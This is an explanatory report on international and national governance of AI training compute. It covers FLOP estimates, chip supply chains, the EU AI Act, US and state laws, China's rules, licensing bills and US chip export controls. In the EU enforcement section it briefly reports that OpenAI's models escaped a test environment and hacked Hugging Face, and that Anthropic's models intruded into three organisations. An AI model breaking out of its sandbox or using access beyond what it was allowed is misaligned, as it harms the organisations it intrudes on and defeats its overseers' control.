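# International coordination over AI training compute: the proposals, the rules and the pilots so far

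## What training compute is and why governments look at it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest training runs on public record used several times 10^26 FLOP and ran on specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

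Some governments already use the amount of training compute to decide which AI developers have duties towards them. Various proposals would go further and base international agreements on it. Under these agreements, countries would report, license, limit or jointly monitor the largest training runs, and would check on one another largely through the chips. As of early December 2026, no known international regime does this.

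Governments look at training compute mostly because they can regulate it early. A developer has to assemble the chips before training and can estimate roughly how much compute it will need, so a rule tied to compute can apply before there is any model to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that rules about capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

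### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the computer takes in text in small pieces called tokens (a token is often a short word or part of a longer one), predicts each next piece, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction better. Making the prediction costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so two operations. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, which adds four. Hence the standard rule of thumb:

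C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For example, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it reported that the model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases much of the writing on compute relies on, lists the same figure.

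In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters work on any one token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also the figure in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure eighteen times too high and wrongly place the model above the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

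A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the job achieved, known as utilisation. The EU's guidance on its AI Act sets out both methods. In *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models far below the EU threshold, the estimate for the large model used utilisation values measured on the smaller one. It came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. The difference is harmless for a model at about a twentieth of the threshold, but for one close to it, the choice of assumption could decide whether the law applies.

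Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute. Epoch AI rates its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on what the developer has disclosed. When a company discloses too little, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

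Epoch AI defines "training compute" as the compute used in the final training run, excluding the experiments that led up to it. By that count, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although Epoch thinks the total compute used to develop it was probably higher. Epoch also found that final runs made up less than half of research and development spending on computing at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A rule that counts only final runs would miss most of these companies' research computing.

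### From operations to chips

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). With that speed, one can estimate how many chips it would take to reach a FLOP threshold in a given time.

The chip usually used for comparison is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed is just under 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real jobs run well below the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% of peak, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip performs roughly 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

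Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s according to Epoch AI, provides a rough check. At the same rate, that cluster would need 67 days of continuous computing to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is plausible.

The table applies the same conversion to several models and two legal thresholds. The model figures are Epoch's estimates, except the one for DeepSeek-V3, and the estimates for the two GPT models are imprecise. The last column puts every figure on a common scale, so it does not show the hardware each developer used.

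| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 950 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 18,500 |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 133,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |

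Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Another run has probably surpassed it, but several leading developers do not publish enough to confirm this. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier (the most advanced) language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 were well above 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, and GPT-5 shows that growth is not smooth.

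The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. One former record holder, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If the whole site could work on one job at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest site in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

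A threshold in FLOP applies to a training job, which may finish within a week at the biggest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can set its threshold in FLOP/s instead. A limit on speed applies to the cluster, the set of linked chips, whatever it is running. This is easier to check from outside, but it also covers a great deal of computing unrelated to training.

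US export controls use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a single chip. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 is a little under 16,000. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and the product is the same. The multiplication is there for that reason: a chip gains no advantage on paper from doing more but coarser arithmetic. (Nvidia's advertising often gives speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers. The export rules ignore that shortcut.)

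### Who makes the chips

Several steps in making an AI chip depend on one or a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture almost all advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

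Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia leads, but AMD, Amazon and Google have their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. A registry that covered only Nvidia's products would therefore miss a large share of chips. One that started at TSMC's factories would also cover most of the rival designs.

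Huawei in China is the important exception, because US controls bar it from using TSMC. Its Ascend chips fill a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch estimates has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. This suggests that China's separate chip supply is still much smaller than TSMC's.

Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three. The comparison is fair as to how many manufacturers would need monitoring, but it does not settle who would monitor them. The firms at the most concentrated steps are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and none is Chinese. One side of the US-China rivalry therefore holds the leverage that makes controls practicable, and an international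 agreement would have to bridge that rivalry.

### Four properties

The most cited statement of the case comes from nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm, and a trained model too, at almost no cost. Chips are objects. From this and from the state of the industry they derive four properties:

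- Compute is detectable. A large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier or a government can keep chips from a particular user.
- It is quantifiable. People can measure, report and verify how much of it there is.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, in the way just described.

They argue that governments can use these to see who is developing what, steer resources towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless development. They do not recommend particular measures, and say they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

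Concentration looks like the firmest of the four properties at present. The others hold best for very large runs under one government's authority and are weaker across borders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, repeats most of the list but points out that a developer shut out in one country can rent data-centre capacity in another. Compute is quantifiable in the sense that an owner can measure its own without much trouble, as the worked examples show. Proving that figure to a rival who suspects a lie is harder, and the board found that expert opinion on doing so through the hardware itself ranged from feasible within two years to impossible. Relying on any of the four assumes, as *The Closing Window* (2026) spells out, that dangerous models will continue to need large, monitored clusters and that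 models trained below the threshold will remain harmless.

### What governments can demand, and what counts as a pilot

The lightest requirement is that a developer report a large training run to an authority, before or after it happens. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the developer would notify its government or an international body in advance, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before granting access.

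A licence goes further, because a run may not start until someone approves it. Belfield compares this to the approval regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Governments can also restrict access by denying chips or rented computing power to those outside a scheme. Export controls work this way, and Belfield would extend the idea so that only states with certified domestic rules could import advanced chips. A cap forbids runs above a certain size. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which on the conversion above is about 290 H100s running for a hundred days.

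These demands need very different amounts of checking. A domestic reporting duty can rely on courts, auditors and whistleblowers. A cap between rival powers is worth little unless each side is confident it could detect even one large training run hidden by the other.

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some ideas for governing compute were already at the pilot stage. People use the word "pilot" for three different things, and progress on one is easily mistaken for progress on another. The first is a law in force, which binds developers in one jurisdiction. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 both apply, while the federal US reporting rule at 10^26 is gone, as *Beyond Training* (2026) records. The second is a technical prototype, which shows that a piece of monitoring equipment or software can work. Laboratories have built some, but a working prototype doesn't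 oblige anyone to install it. The third is a diplomatic channel, such as the dialogue on AI between the United States and China, which has not so far given either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

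## Requiring developers to report or license large training runs

The argument for reporting rules is that governments know too little without them. Until recently, Belfield writes, governments learnt about a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them in advance, and they had to judge its risks by guessing or from harm already done. Without earlier information, a government cannot arrange tests before release or tell whether a company is secretly training a large model. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly found that policymakers were poorly equipped to measure how fast AI systems that do AI research were advancing. It wanted Congress to make companies disclose how they manage the risks.

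Supporters also like a compute threshold because it exempts small developers. Hardly any university or start-up can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. Belfield expected only a few companies to make runs on that scale, once or twice a year, and compliance to cost them little compared with development, though critics dispute this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from another Washington think tank, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in Epoch AI's data for May 2026. Undisclosed runs probably make the true numbers higher.

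The laws in force provide only part of the oversight this argument supports. Most impose no requirements on a developer until it releases a model, after training has ended.

### The US federal rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States once had a rule that applied during training. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model had performed in safety tests.

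For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. About 29 H100s could reach that in 100 days, so this part of the order did cover small laboratories. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train.

The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with fast internal networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster half that size would need 58 days, and its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

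In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement. The rule would have required companies to tell BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions. BIS never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

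Some reporting had taken place by then. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report. But the Act keeps such reports confidential, and officials have not published what they learnt. The Act allows a fine of at most $10,000 for wilful refusal, which is negligible for a frontier developer, but it also allows up to a year in prison.

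The federal government now relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, which can legally decline to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models.

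### The EU AI Act

The European Union has a notification duty like the one the United States dropped. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Developers allocate chips to a large run in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise places the duty at the development stage.

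A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it does not. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

Articles 53 and 54 set basic duties for providers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. CSIS notes that the Code requires outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the provider cannot find suitable experts.

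Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year. The Commission's powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office usually starts with a request for information under Article 91, and a false or incomplete answer can bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its most severe option is to make a provider withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

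The Office sent its first requests in late August 2026, to more than thirty companies. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa. No public account suggests that any request concerned an unreported training run.

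In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had intruded into three organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

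These cases could settle how early the Act applies. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission may receive little beyond the notification while a model is still in training.

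### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold from Biden's order but does not require developers to announce training runs. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

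Using published compute estimates, CSIS could identify only OpenAI and xAI as exceeding both the compute and revenue thresholds. The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions in investment but no product to sell is subject only to the lighter duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises an earlier federal draft for a similar flaw.

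So far, the public has mainly received safety frameworks and model reports under SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly, anonymised summary of incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue tests. Legislators dropped mandatory outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to CSIS, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators, by contrast, made outside audits compulsory in their own 2026 bill, SB 315.

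### China

China regulates AI services offered to the public rather than training runs. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, which have applied since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. Reviewers look mainly at the training data and the service's outputs, especially on politically forbidden subjects. Hundreds of services have gone through the process.

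In practice this is close to a licence to launch, and it is stricter at launch than anything in California or New York. But the Measures contain no compute threshold, and they exempt research and internal use. A company could therefore train the largest model in the country and file nothing until it wanted to offer the model to the public, even though a small public chatbot needs a filing. Belfield mentions a draft AI law for China that did use training compute, but it has not become law.

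### Licensing

Licensing is a stronger demand than reporting because it requires approval in advance. OpenAI supported it in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a legislative outline. Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

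Belfield proposes introducing licensing gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators write for nuclear power plants. It would cover the model's expected capabilities, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors would comment on it. Eventually the regulator could refuse permission. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be modest, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully and assess their risks.

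The advantage of licensing training runs is that it can stop a dangerous model from being built. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent the damage a model could do before then if it is stolen, is used inside the company or escapes from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

The regulator would have little evidence for judging an application, because of the same uncertainty about capabilities that leads Belfield to rely on compute. It could assess the developer better than the model. It could check the developer's defences against theft, its plan for tests during the run and its conditions for stopping, but it would have only a forecast, mostly the applicant's own, of whether the finished model would be dangerous.

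None of the jurisdictions described here requires a licence to train a model. California came closest with SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training began, to have a safety plan and a way to carry out a full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that, in general, the most demanding proposals in American states failed and those that resembled existing company practice became law.

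### The bills before Congress

The main federal bills of late 2026 follow the same pattern, and none would require developers to get approval before training. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would cover any developer that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer would have to publish a report when it releases the model and report any critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

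Further duties would depend on a company's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verifier to assess its safety measures continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in that top group.

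The bill requires large developers to register, but the only licences it creates are for the verifiers. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contact people, but has no entry for training runs, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting it.

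It does contain one real power over training. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would first have to learn of the danger, and at the largest companies the verifier would have 72 hours to pass on such a finding. At smaller ones, the government would depend mostly on what the developers noticed and chose to report.

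Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to licensing. Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to submit it to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on congress.wiki provides for classified tests and for specialists to attack the models as sophisticated criminals might. Because the requirement applies before release rather than before training, a company could still train any model it liked.

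Two other proposals would rely on emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against a model that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and what Jacobs's office calls a "targeted emergency authority" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

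The sponsors disagree over how far federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal minimum. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses.

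### One model under all the rules

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than Llama 3.1 405B took. On the usual conversion, the training run would occupy about 8,700 H100s for 100 days. The company wants to sell the model worldwide.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What the company owes for this model |
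|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 per second | Nothing; the cluster has about a twelfth of the threshold speed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Nothing |
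| China's Interim Measures | None | Security assessment and filing, if it offers the model to the Chinese public |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | Nothing |

If the company kept the model off the European market, it could train it in the United States without notifying any government.

The answer would change if the training data were mostly DNA or protein sequences, because the training compute would then be 300 times the biological threshold in Biden's order. It could also change later, because California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) done after the original training run towards the total. A further 7 × 10^25 operations would bring the same model up to the SB 53 threshold.

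### How far the laws fit together

CSIS found that American and European rules are fairly similar in what they ask of a covered developer, which is to assess and reduce the risks and publish a safety framework. It says this is because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025. The rules differ much more on which models to cover. The state laws, the federal bills and South Korea's AI Basic Act all use Biden's threshold of 10^26, but the EU's is ten times lower.

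The methods for counting compute also differ. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act add up the original run and later modifications. The Commission's guidelines also include compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the same model can have a higher total under EU rules than under California's. The thresholds may also change separately. The Commission can amend its threshold, but it had not committed to doing so when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments were urging an update. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the Act's threshold but not lower it.

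A developer whose model caused a serious incident would face several reporting deadlines, with each report going to a different office. New York would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, while the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

Governments share very little of what they receive with each other. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general see the federal reports, but that sharing would be domestic. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, but no such arrangement for training-run notices is publicly known. Belfield hoped that national regimes would converge through the international network of AI safety institutes. The network's members have run joint tests, but they do not share developers' filings.

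The EU comes closest to overseeing developers across borders. The Commission has demanded information from both American and Chinese developers, which it can do because those companies want to sell in Europe. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to this oversight. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the dispute.

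## Controlling who may buy or rent advanced chips

The United States has leverage over anyone who wants advanced chips, much as the EU has over developers that want European customers. It has used that leverage since October 2022, which gives export controls the longest record of any form of compute governance. The controls can work without China's agreement because the countries that dominate the supply chain allow sales to some buyers on conditions and refuse others.

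In official documents, the controls are mainly meant to preserve an advantage over China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its early rules as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, makes a safety case for the controls. It disputes the claim that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it. Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, and American chips help Chinese developers stay that close. The article argues that with fewer chips they would fall further behind, and American developers could spend longer on safety without losing their lead.

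Export controls cannot make AI developers slow down. As 80,000 Hours points out, the White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race", and a company with a longer lead may use it to build the next model sooner. The safety argument for export controls therefore also depends on a domestic policy that requires developers to slow down, and no American law in force does this.

Access to chips can also serve as an inducement. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2025 that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States. Countries that want their own clusters have reason to accept American terms. So far those terms have covered who uses the chips and how well the buyer guards them, but not domestic safety rules, which Belfield's proposed import rule would cover.

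### The first controls and the rental gap

From October 2022, companies needed a licence to send chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. The United States can apply this rule to chips made in Taiwan because it claims jurisdiction over foreign products that depend on American software or equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first looked at two properties together, a chip's computing speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept selling to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these modified chips, called H800s. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the data-exchange test, so the H800 needed a licence too.

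The 2023 rule also barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether this covered renting out the chips. BIS had long advised that computing capacity sold as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. So Chinese companies could apparently rent the best chips even though they could not buy them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

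Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies renting data-centre capacity. Both trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to people with knowledge of the arrangements who spoke to the Financial Times (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). The move offshore sped up after April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

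In January 2024 BIS proposed a "know your customer" rule for renting chips inside the United States, but it never issued a final version. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to tell the Commerce Department when one of those customers trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

### A quota for most of the world

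In its last week, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The weight controls would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

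The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. The roughly 120 countries in between each got a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. On the usual conversion, a country that put its whole quota into one cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but would need most of a year to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

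A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting them against its quota, and governments that adopted American-style controls could double their quotas. Data-centre companies that met security standards could win authorisation for much more. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accepted safety and security conditions. This was the closest any measure adopted by the United States has come to a general offer of chips in exchange for good conduct.

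The rule never operated. In May 2025, two days before most of its duties were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments had objected to it. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

### Deals with the Gulf states and sales to China

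The Trump administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American firms building there. The Emirates agreed to align their national security rules with American ones and to prevent the chips from reaching others. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed company Humain also announced large chip purchases.

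Approvals took until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The full terms are not public, so the deals are hard to judge and hard for other countries to copy, whereas any government could read the Diffusion Rule and work out what it would have to do. Since November 2026, chip exports to the Emirates have again needed a licence unless the parties have prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

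In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

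The sales are allowed only if shipments of a chip to China do not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep military users and blacklisted companies from getting remote access. These checks would be difficult to enforce inside China. They may not have mattered much so far, since Business Standard described Nvidia in November 2026 as having lost access to the Chinese market.

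### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. It released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule came into force on 19 November. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in American government documents.)

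A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Those companies are the ones with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Besides China, the embargoed group includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. Divided by the TPP of one H100, the limit comes to:

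12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA (2026) puts the figure at about 750. At 40% of their peak, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take a customer renting exactly that many chips.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | just over 1 year |
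| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 10 years |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 52 years |

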